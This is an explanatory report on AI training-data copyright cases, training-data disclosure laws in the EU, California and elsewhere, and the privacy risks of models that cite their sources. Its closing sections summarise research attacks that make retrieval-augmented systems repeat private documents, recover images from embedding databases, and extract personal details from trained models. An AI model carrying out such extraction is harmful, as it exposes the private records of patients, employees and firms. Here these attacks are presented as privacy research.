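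The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position in a brief it asked to file on 29 October. Rijo reports that the foundation considers training ChatGPT's models likely to be fair use, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. The system's log of the pages it fetched would be the best evidence of the second practice.

### The European exceptions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research by universities, libraries and similar institutions. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers. Its main conditions are that the developer has lawful access to the work and that the rightsholder has not reserved the right to mine it. For material on the open web, rightsholders normally have to make this reservation, known as an opt-out, in machine-readable form.

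A case under Article 4 could therefore depend on what a website's files contained on the day a crawler visited. With the article about the closed bridge, Publisher A may have reserved its rights in March, a month after the developer copied the site, or the developer may have taken the text from another site that reprinted it without a reservation. A citation of A's article would look the same in every case. To determine what happened, the auditor would need the crawler's log, with dates and addresses, and an archived copy of the site's opt-out file.

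Szpunar's November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v. Google* would leave most training within this exception, but the EU's highest court has not yet ruled. Meanwhile, national courts have addressed whether a trained model can itself be an unlawful copy, a question the directive doesn't clearly answer.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that storing song lyrics in OpenAI's models and reproducing them in ChatGPT's output both infringed copyright. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the output with the lyrics and concluded that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and that the models contained them in reproducible form. It reasoned that the exception for text and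 data mining covers copies made to analyse a text, but not a lasting copy in the model's weights. The ruling was still open to appeal.

The court decided the case on reproduction, which GEMA proved in much the same way as researchers extract books. A bare citation of a song's title would have added nothing to that proof, but it might have helped GEMA choose which of its many thousands of songs to test, if the model could name songs that nobody had thought to ask about.

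A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. The photo agency Getty Images had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available there. Judge Joanna Smith held that software could in principle be such a copy, but that this model was not one because it didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty won only on a few trademark points, over generated images that included its watermark.

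Getty's main claim lacked evidence of where the training computers were, so even a list of every photograph used in training would not have been enough. The two courts had different evidence on whether a model stores copies of the works it was trained on. OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics almost unchanged, whereas Getty's remaining claim did not rest on photographs recovered from the model. The rulings might therefore conflict less than they appear to, although they also apply different laws.

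British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed extending it to commercial training unless rights holders opt out, as in the EU. Many musicians, authors and publishers objected strongly.

### Free use, opt-out or payment

Some governments and companies want developers to be free to train on any work, with copyright applying only to what the model produces. OpenAI and Microsoft hold this view of American law, and Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft asked the Manhattan court for judgment on that ground. Rijo lists others who filed briefs in support, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, Authors Alliance and several law professors. Some supporters have a financial interest. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in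 OpenAI, and Big Tech companies back the Chamber of Progress, an advocacy group. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that the group asked the administration to intervene about ten months before the government did.

The best argument for free use is that a model learns general patterns from a text, such as how English sentences work, and copyright has never given authors control over those. If the model later reproduces protected wording, the author can sue over that. The US government also argues that requiring licences would hurt competition, because perhaps only the largest developers could afford them, and that most of the money would go to established publishers. If free use were the rule, nearly every case would depend on whether the model had reproduced protected text, so a citation would be of little use to an author unless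 it led to copied text.

An opt-out leaves the choice with rightsholders but requires them to act. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, makes a detailed economic case for keeping the EU's version. Meta paid for the study, which Biga wrote for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. His main argument is about transaction costs. A developer can check a machine-readable reservation automatically, but it can't negotiate with the owner of every web page. If every owner had a veto, he argues, a valuable resource would go largely unused.

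Biga estimates that unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's economic output by 2035, compared with a system in which developers need permission first. The opt-out would preserve €942 billion (79%) of that gain, and the remaining €258 billion would be lost because owners could refuse. These figures depend on his assumption that compulsory licensing would slow AI development substantially, which supporters of licensing dispute. His argument about transaction costs is stronger than the estimates, and its validity does not depend on who funded it.

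An opt-out offers limited protection because authors often don't control where their work appears. A novelist can't attach a reservation to a pirated copy or a long quotation on someone else's blog. Many authors will also learn about the option only after developers have collected their work. A citation could help an author who did opt out in time, because it might be the first sign that a developer had ignored the reservation.

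Supporters of licensing, including the news publishers and the Copyright Alliance, want developers to ask permission first and pay. Kupferschmid (2026), in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone*, reports over 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies and notes that fair use is an issue in most of them. Chhabria made perhaps the best argument for payment in *Kadrey*. He wrote that developers expect to earn enormous sums from these models and will find a way to pay for copyrighted books if they really need them. Some developers already pay publishers. In its brief, the government points out that these agreements can cover things other than the right to train, such as access to current or paywalled articles.

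If the law required a licence to train on protected text, a copyright audit would be much simpler. A developer that had trained on a work and could not produce a licence for it would lose, regardless of its purpose or any harm to the work's market. A source citation would be most valuable as evidence under this rule, provided that it came from a reliable list of training documents.

The legal scholars Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia have proposed a statutory right to payment for Europe, as a compromise between licensing and free use. Developers could train without permission but would have to pay creators, probably through collecting societies like GEMA. This avoids millions of negotiations and can direct money to authors who signed away their copyright years ago, but an author who objects to AI training on principle could not refuse. A flat levy would need no evidence about individual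 works, but a society would still have to divide the money. It could do so by citation counts, though that would bring the distortions of paying by citation.

### A presumption that the developer used the work

Another proposal, a bill that Laure Darcos and other French senators introduced in December 2025, would change who has to prove membership. A court would presume that a developer had used a protected work if any indication from the model's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had not used the work.

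The argument for a presumption is that the developer has the training data and the author doesn't. Without one, someone who wrote an obscure book may lose a good case for lack of evidence. For the same reason, courts in other areas of law sometimes place the burden of proof on the party that controls the records.

Biga regards a rebuttable presumption, like compulsory licensing, as a major barrier to data access. It is hard to prove that something is absent from trillions of tokens, especially for a small company that trained on a collection somebody else assembled. A developer with an index like OLMoTrace's could quickly show that a book's original wording was absent, but not that it had not trained on a translation or a paraphrase.

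The presumption would settle only whether the text was used in training. A developer that failed to rebut it could still argue that the training was lawful under an exception, and a French court would have to decide that separately.

Source citations would fit this rule well because they don't have to be conclusive. If a model repeatedly named a particular book in answers about its contents, that would almost certainly make it plausible that the developer had used the book. The developer could correct any mistaken citations by opening its records. But the rule could also discourage developers from teaching models to cite sources, since competitors whose models don't cite them would give authors much less evidence.

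## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Laws in the European Union and California require developers that offer models there to publish a description of their training data, even if no one has sued them. Neither law requires a list of individual works. An author may learn from these descriptions where to look for a book or article, but will seldom learn whether it was in the training data.

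### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The rule covers any such model placed on the EU market, even if it is free and open. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

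The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers must fill in. How much detail they must give depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
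| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Names and behaviour of the crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and a list of the main domains |
| Users | Whether the developer used their data, and which of its products the data came from |
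| Other AI models | Which models generated training data |
| Anything else | A description in words |

The developer also describes on the form how it respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it removed illegal content. It reports the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper limit of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower limit. Maynard compared eleven summaries and found Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as an open model with only three billion weights. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures and criticises the Commission in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* for settling for broad ranges.

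The domain list is the most detailed part of the form. The developer has to list the top 10% of the web domains (such as example.com) it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them. That list would almost certainly include a national newspaper, but probably not a novelist's website with a dozen pages. The newspaper would still not learn which of its articles the developer had used.

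The list also covers only what the developer scraped itself or had someone scrape for it. Ready-made collections such as Common Crawl count as public datasets, which the developer only has to name and link to. If a developer took Publisher A's report on the closed bridge from Common Crawl, the summary would not have to include A's domain, however much of A's site was in the training data.

A pirated collection of books could also go unnamed. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used for training. Suppose a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, including 200,000 pirated books of about 130,000 tokens each:

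200,000 × 130,000 = 26 billion tokens

26 billion ÷ 10 trillion = 0.26%

If the collection was free to download, as pirated collections often are, it would seem to fit the form's definition of a public dataset. At 0.26%, it would need only a general description, which could also cover other small datasets.

The Commission left out much of this detail on purpose. The Act requires it to take account of trade secrets, so developers don't have to give the exact mix of sources on the form. They have to give little information about licensed data because the rightsholders are already parties to the licences. The Commission also considers a list of individual works too detailed to count as the "summary" the Act requires. It recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that isn't listed on the form, but developers can refuse.

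The form requires no information about the pages a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the model is also trained on them. A publisher whose main complaint is copying in search-based answers will therefore find little relevant information in a summary.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the duty. It can order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the summary is adequate, but it won't investigate whether a developer used a particular work. An author who suspects the summary hides a pirated book can complain to the Office, but would still have to prove the copying elsewhere.

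The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says the Office was very cooperative earlier but now expects developers to have their documents ready. The Office also asked developers of the most advanced models about their further duties under the Act.

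### Two published summaries

In the first six months, few developers published summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, drew up 242 checks for grading the summaries. By January 2026 they had found only four, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered one question about its data sources by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

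Many more summaries appeared around the time enforcement began. Blankvoort and Pandit's lab, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a public list of them called *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 by 7 August. By early December, the list had grown to 80, and the lab thought another 46 models needed a summary but didn't have one.

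OpenAI and the Swiss National AI Institute filled in the same form differently. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a commercial model. The institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, a group of models with public weights and training data.

| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
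| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | 18 named datasets, with links |
| Licensed data | "Other": partnerships that may give access to archives | None |
| Other private datasets | Yes, unnamed | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | Yes, but no name or details |
| Domains crawled | Kinds of website only | No answer |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
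| AI-generated data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and from unnamed specialised models | Yes, but no details |

The form asks for a list of domains. OpenAI answers that the most relevant ones include academic and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites", so a newspaper can't tell whether it is included. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

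OpenAI's mention of Common Crawl is also of limited use because Common Crawl regularly releases new collections of web pages, and the summary doesn't identify which ones OpenAI used. An author could find a page in one collection and still not know whether OpenAI had downloaded it or later filtered the page out. The summary for GPT-5.5 contains the same sentence about Common Crawl, apart from the model's name, so comparing the two summaries wouldn't reveal any change in what OpenAI took from it.

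OpenAI says it crawled pages from approximately March 2013 to May 2026, although the company only started in 2015. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that OpenAI's California disclosure puts the start of its data collection at around 2018. The 2013 date may refer to pages that somebody else collected. To work out whether OpenAI copied an article before or after an opt-out, a rightsholder would need to know which date applies to that article.

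An author can download the datasets named for Apertus and search them for a sentence from their work. The institute also links to a complete list of the original training datasets and to code for preparing the data, although it had not yet released all the code for version 1.5. The code matters because the institute removed pages from sites that had opted out, including pages from crawls going back to 2013, so a page in a public dataset may not have been used to train the model.

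To stop Apertus from memorising passages longer than 50 tokens, the institute says it did not train the model to predict about one token in 50. If this works, an auditor who tries to extract a book from Apertus will recover very little, even if the book was in the training data. The author could still find out whether it was there by searching the open datasets.

Naming the datasets also lets outsiders check the developer's claims. For example, the institute says that it excluded material under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. But one of its speech datasets, People's Speech, is partly under such a licence. The institute may have used only the other part, and outsiders can ask whether it did. They cannot ask such specific questions about the private datasets used to train GPT-6 Astra, because those datasets are unnamed.

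The Apertus summary is also incomplete, disclosing that the developer used crawlers and generated data but giving no details of either. On 5 August, the lab gave it a C for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, mainly because of the missing crawler details (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). The lab now lists the model with grades of B+ and A+, compared with C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra. These grades don't measure compliance with the law, since the researchers chose how to weight each question and counted optional answers as well as required ones.

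### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. It exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence, but has no exemption for small companies.

The summary must cover twelve items:

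- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
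- whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used the datasets
- whether the developer used AI-generated data

Several of these questions have predictable answers. Any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text, so an author learns almost nothing when a developer confirms that its data includes some. The sources or owners of the datasets would be more useful to know, but the law doesn't make clear how precisely a developer must identify them. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a simple list of sources would be enough, even if it didn't show who owned or supplied each dataset. If so, a developer that bought several datasets through a broker might have to disclose very little.

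California requires some details that the EU doesn't, such as when the developer first used the data, but not the domains or crawler names that the EU requires. OpenAI's California disclosure describes its systems together, under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and AI-generated data, most of which an illustrator or novelist could have guessed.

California's AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. It also has no provisions on trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*). The EU form specifies which details a developer can withhold, but in California the courts now have to decide that.

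### xAI's challenge

xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argued that the law violated the US Constitution in three ways. According to the company, California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak and using wording too vague to follow.

xAI argues that developers put effort into finding good data, and that a competitor who could read where xAI found its data could use the same sources without repeating the search. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's claim that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", and Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) quotes the company's warning that enforcement would "gut the AI industry". California replies that xAI hasn't identified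 any trade secret that it would have to publish.

The speech argument depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is closely fitted to that reason. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which states can more easily require companies to provide. It says people can use them to compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) and argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about commercial products circulate.

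On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's training data disclosure law while the case continues. He thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than the test xAI wanted. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but to get the injunction the company had to show that it was likely to win. Bernal wrote that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made that difficult to find (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

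xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now, so even a decision for xAI wouldn't finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

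Forrest's question points to a weakness in California's position. As long as a few general sentences count as a high-level summary, xAI can comply without revealing much, and its claim that it is losing trade secrets looks weak. xAI has also published a summary for Grok 4.5 under the EU rules. But the list of twelve items is open-ended, and xAI's claim would be much stronger if the state could use the same wording to demand the name of every supplier. A ruling that accepted the law because it requires so little might discourage California from asking for anything an author could use.

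Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that a broad ruling in the case might undermine other laws that require AI companies to disclose information. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers AB 2013 modest on its face but thinks the constitutional arguments are worth following.

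### Proposals to identify individual works

A second California bill, AB 412, would do much more to help authors find out whether developers trained on their work. It would require developers to document the registered copyrighted works that they know they used in training, and to respond when an owner asks about a work. The state Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate that year.

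The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that developers couldn't comply because no usable list of registered works exists. The US Copyright Office's catalogue contains titles, names and registration numbers, but not the text a developer would need to compare a work with its training data. Many works share a title, and one registration can cover a whole issue of a newspaper. Nobody has the collection of texts needed to identify every registered work among billions of web pages.

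This is a good argument against making developers compile a complete list, but a weaker one against making them answer requests, because an owner who asks about a book can supply the text. OLMoTrace shows that searching for exact wording is feasible, though the developer would first have to build an index. Owners might hesitate to send an unpublished manuscript to a company they suspect of copying, but private matching could reduce this problem.

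Senator Peter Welch and others reintroduced the TRAIN Act in Congress in July 2025. It would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on one of their works ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the training material or records that identify the works. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied them. Like the French bill, the act would put a developer that withheld information at a legal disadvantage, but the owner would first have to request a subpoena.

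An earlier House bill, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, would have required developers to give the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works they had used. It lapsed at the end of that Congress.

The completeness of a list of works depends on how well the developer searches for them. In a lawsuit over training on magazines, Meta identified only nine issues from a 17-year period. The judge said that the likelihood of Meta having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Any law that requires developers to identify works would have to give somebody the power to check their answers.

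The British government hasn't decided whether to require developers to disclose their training data. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, calls for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training, in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. After it gathered more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a reply, the government said on 27 August 2026 that greater transparency could help rightsholders and that it was considering such a duty as part of a wider review. Its report in March had found that the creative industries wanted more transparency but that people disagreed about what developers should disclose. It added that any rule would have to be useful in practice, workable and proportionate.

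Japan introduced a non-binding code in August 2026. The December 2025 draft asked developers to publish general information about their training data and to tell a rightsholder preparing legal action whether the data included a particular web address. That answer would be more useful to many authors than an EU summary, but developers could decline to follow the draft's principles if they explained why.

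### How much detail each measure requires

The table arranges these measures from the least detailed disclosure to the most detailed.

| Level of detail | Example | Required now | Proposed or voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category | "Public web text" | California, and the EU for small public datasets and most private ones | Japan's code |
| Dataset | Common Crawl | The EU for large public datasets, and possibly California | |
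| Domain | example.com | The EU for the main domains a developer scrapes | The EU's recommended answers about other domains |
| Work | One novel or article | Neither | AB 412, the TRAIN Act and the British petition |
| Output | The sources behind one answer | Neither | None |

None of these measures would require a model to cite its sources. The EU summary describes the data used in training, California's twelve items all concern datasets, and the proposals for disclosing individual works concern what the developer copied. A developer whose model correctly cited every training document would still have to provide a separate summary in both the EU and California.

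How much detail a disclosure needs depends on who is using it. A list of the domains that training data came from could help a publisher that owns a whole website, because the publisher could then demand a licence or prepare a lawsuit. The list would be less useful to a freelance writer whose articles are spread over twenty sites, and almost useless to a novelist whose book came from a pirate archive. The novelist would need to know whether the training data included the book itself.

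Developers' strongest objection to disclosing finer detail is that it would help competitors. xAI argues on appeal that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* replies that the major developers train on roughly the same public data, so their domain lists would be nearly identical. If that is right, publishing the lists would reveal little to a rival. But nobody outside the companies can confirm this until the companies publish their lists, and it applies only to public data. A developer might have an advantage in an unusual private dataset or in the way it mixes and filters its sources, and the EU form already lets it keep most of this secret.

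The cost of making a domain list is a less convincing objection. OpenAI says it filters its data using websites' opt-out files and a US government list of piracy sites. To do this, it has to know which domain each page came from, so counting the pages from each domain shouldn't be difficult. Developers with far less money have also produced some of the best summaries. The AI Accountability Lab gave its highest grades to Pleias, a French company, and its leading group also includes the Swiss institute and OpenLLM France. The Swiss institute had an easier task because it had chosen from the start to use public data.

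Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright lawsuits also encourage developers to be vague about their training data. Developers are less likely to give this reason in a brief. Because courts can award damages for each work, each title on a published list could become a separate claim. Even a developer that expected to win on fair use might not want its opponents to know which books to sue over.

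Orr doubts that more detailed lists would make companies accountable. He argues that people can know what is in a dataset and still know little about why the developer included it or how to object. Outsiders don't know how a crawler finds new pages or which ones it collects first, yet both can fill a dataset with older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. According to Orr, when developers document their work afterwards, they make a series of improvised decisions look orderly and inevitable.

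Orr's point is more persuasive for questions about bias than for copyright. A researcher who wants to know why a model handles some languages badly needs to know how the developer chose and filtered its pages. An author who wants to know whether a novel was in the training data first needs a yes or no. But Orr's point does matter to an author who opted out, who needs to know when the crawler visited, how it read the opt-out file and whether the developer later removed what it had already collected. The Apertus summary answers the last question. OpenAI writes that its crawler is designed to respect opt-outs and that the company takes steps to apply them to public web datasets, but it doesn't explain whether it removes pages collected before a site opted out.

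*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares current disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have made too little use of research on what makes disclosures effective. A rule might be effective for authors without requiring a longer public document if developers kept a complete record of their training data and answered questions from people who can show that a work is theirs. This would also avoid publishing the titles of medical records, company memos and other private documents in the data.

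## How source identifiers expose private text

A public list of training documents can expose private titles, and a model that cites its sources can reveal the same titles one answer at a time, along with some of the documents' contents.

Suppose an Irish manufacturer is thinking of selling its Leeds factory, and someone at head office writes a memo called "Draft terms for the sale of the Leeds plant". The memo gives £40 million as the lowest price the board would accept. It mentions that the finance director, Orla Keane, will miss the negotiations because she is having cancer treatment, and that a steel supplier has agreed to a 12% discount on condition that the company keeps it secret. An employee leaves the memo in an unprotected web folder over a weekend, and a crawler copies it. A developer then includes the copy in the training data for a model that cites its sources.

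### Five ways the memo gets out

A user asks the model how many people work at the Leeds plant. The model answers and cites "Draft terms for the sale of the Leeds plant". The number of staff isn't secret, but the title reveals the sale. If the software limits the model to real titles, even an incorrect citation discloses a real title.

Huang and colleagues had a language model write titles for web pages that lacked a good one, so a file its author had cautiously called "Document 4" could get a much more revealing title.

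The citation also confirms that the memo exists and that the developer has a copy. Suppose a newspaper has reported rumours of a sale and the company has refused to comment. If an ordinary chatbot produced the memo's title, the company could plausibly say the chatbot had made it up, but it couldn't plausibly say that of a model that only cites real training documents.

For some documents, most of the harm comes from confirming that they were in the training data. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) points out that if a developer trains a model on patients with one disease, showing that someone's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis. Outsiders can seldom show this by testing the model. In one of Maricato's experiments, a simple program guessed which texts a model had trained on from their wording alone and reached an AUC of 0.65. Adding evidence from the model's output raised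 this by only about 0.01. The weakness of such tests frustrates authors, but it also protects patients, and source citations would remove that protection.

If the developer replaced the title with a meaningless code, such as 48213, readers could still use the code to link answers from the same source. Suppose the model gives three answers: a manufacturer would accept £40 million for a factory in Leeds, a finance director is having cancer treatment, and a steel supplier gives one customer 12% off. If all three cite 48213, they probably concern the same business, even though none of them names it. Anyone who knows who owns the factory can then work out whose finance director is ill.

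A model can learn which text belongs with a label even if the label is meaningless. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that scrambled web addresses helped a model learn as much as readable ones, apparently because they still grouped related pages. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the memo by training models on chats under randomly assigned usernames. When each chat had appeared 64 times in training, their best model, given a description of a person, picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was close to guessing on the reverse task, choosing the right description for a username.

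Active indexing also trains the model in that reverse direction, from the source to its facts, so the title can be used to retrieve them. Huang and colleagues' instructions list people, organisations, dates and sums of money as subjects for the practice questions, and a privacy filter would remove much the same details. For the memo, the software might write a question about Orla Keane's part in "Draft terms for the sale of the Leeds plant", followed by a detailed answer. After training, anyone who knows the title can ask the same kind of question, and someone who doesn't know it may get it from an earlier citation.

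The answers may be wrong. With active indexing, the model correctly answered fewer than a third of the questions about invented documents. A bidder who asks for the lowest acceptable price might get the real figure, £40 million, or a made-up one. A made-up figure attributed to a real memo could also hurt the company.

A tracing tool can expose private text even if the model would never have produced it, because the tool stores the whole training text. OLMoTrace, for example, shows training passages that share wording with an answer. If the manufacturer trained a model on its own files and gave its staff a similar tool, an employee who asked about steel prices might see the passage about the discount, with the sentence about Keane's treatment just above it.

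### Whether citation makes models leak more

Huang and colleagues leave open whether citation worsens privacy risks, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured this. A fair test would train two models on the same documents and the same amount of generated text, include titles in only one model's training data, and compare how many planted personal details an outsider could recover from each. The closest evidence comes from models that don't cite anything.

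Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorisation from association. A model has memorised an email address if it produces the address when given the text that preceded it in the training data. It has associated the address with its owner if someone who hasn't seen that text can get the address by prompting the model with the owner's name. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron, on 3,238 pairs of names and addresses.

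The largest model completed up to 8.8% of the email addresses when given the text that preceded them. When asked a plain question containing only a name, it got one address right, and a prompt that imitated an email header raised its accuracy to 1.24%. Accuracy rose to as much as 37% when the researchers also supplied the part of the address after the @ sign and some examples. However, a simple rule for guessing addresses from names scored 47%, so a correct answer is not always a leak.

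The researchers considered such models relatively safe because an attacker rarely has the text that precedes a private address, and if that text is public, the attacker can read the address there without the model. Source-to-fact training weakens this argument because it deliberately teaches the model to associate sources with facts. A title is also much easier to get than the exact sentences that precede a secret, especially if the model supplies it.

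Maricato's results on memorisation are less reassuring. Maricato tested Pythia, another family of open research models, on 500 of its training documents that contained a real email address or telephone number. Given the preceding text and 32 attempts, the largest model tested reproduced the exact address or number for 16.6% of the documents, and the smallest did so for 5.6%. Maricato did not count any that the model also produced after unrelated text, since it might produce those anywhere.

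In the largest model, computer code leaked at a rate of 35.8%, compared with 12.1% for ordinary prose. The rate for prose is the better guide for a memo, but it may still overestimate leakage from a commercial chatbot, whose developer can train it to refuse such requests or filter its output.

Wei and colleagues had more control over their models' training data. They inserted invented biographies and randomized how often each appeared. After 16 appearances, someone who already knew most of a biography could almost always extract the rest from a model with eight billion parameters. Someone who knew only the name did much worse. Each fact can help someone extract the next, which is another reason to worry about a code that groups scattered facts.

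The researchers also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies instead of exact copies. When a biography appeared many times, the larger of these models revealed more to someone who knew only the name. This is the closest available comparison with active indexing, which also restates facts in new words. Active indexing could therefore turn a single copy of the memo into many restatements of Keane's illness.

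Timing also affected memorisation. Traces of biographies and other texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, whereas texts that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread throughout. Both teams that trained models to cite documents added the identifiers in an extra round at the end. But memorisation was weaker when the same texts made up a smaller share of a larger training set, so a commercial model might leak less than a small research model.

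*TRAP* (2026) finds that a fine-tuned model memorises the details that records don't share, and that anything that increases the pressure to learn those details worsens this memorisation. Citation training probably adds to the pressure, because a model can only tell memos apart by their distinctive details. It is therefore likely to increase leakage, but the size of the increase is unknown.

### Leaks from retrieval databases and audits

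If a hospital or law firm connects a model to its files through retrieval-augmented generation, the model can leak private text that was never in its training data. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user can word a request so that the model repeats the documents it has just received. Several earlier teams had found that such systems leak information about individual documents.

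*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) reports attacks on databases that contain images. An attacker who had no login and had never seen the data recovered several hundred radiology images or document scans through a public interface. The paper argues that this is a substantial disclosure even if it is a small fraction of the database. That seems right, since each image may concern a different patient.

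Some obvious defences are rather weak. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), substantial leakage remained even when a filter excluded about half of the relevant documents. Adding public documents to the database made the attack slower to find new groups of private records, but once it had found one private record, it could still find similar ones.

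*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025), which proposes another defence, measures leakage partly by counting answers that repeat retrieved text word for word. This count would be useful to a copyright owner, but it misses an answer that reveals the £40 million figure in different words.

A retrieval system can also leak private text through its citations when nobody is attacking it. If the manufacturer's own assistant lists the memo under an answer, an employee who isn't allowed to open the memo can still read its title. The system therefore has to check the employee's permissions before it searches, rather than when the employee clicks the link.

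Audits can expose private data too. Huang, Wu and colleagues built a test for whether a model had trained on an owner's collection, and also tried using it as an attack. The text they drew from fine-tuned models contained more than 20% of the personal identifiers in the training data. The method has to draw out text that resembles the training data, and some of that text is private.

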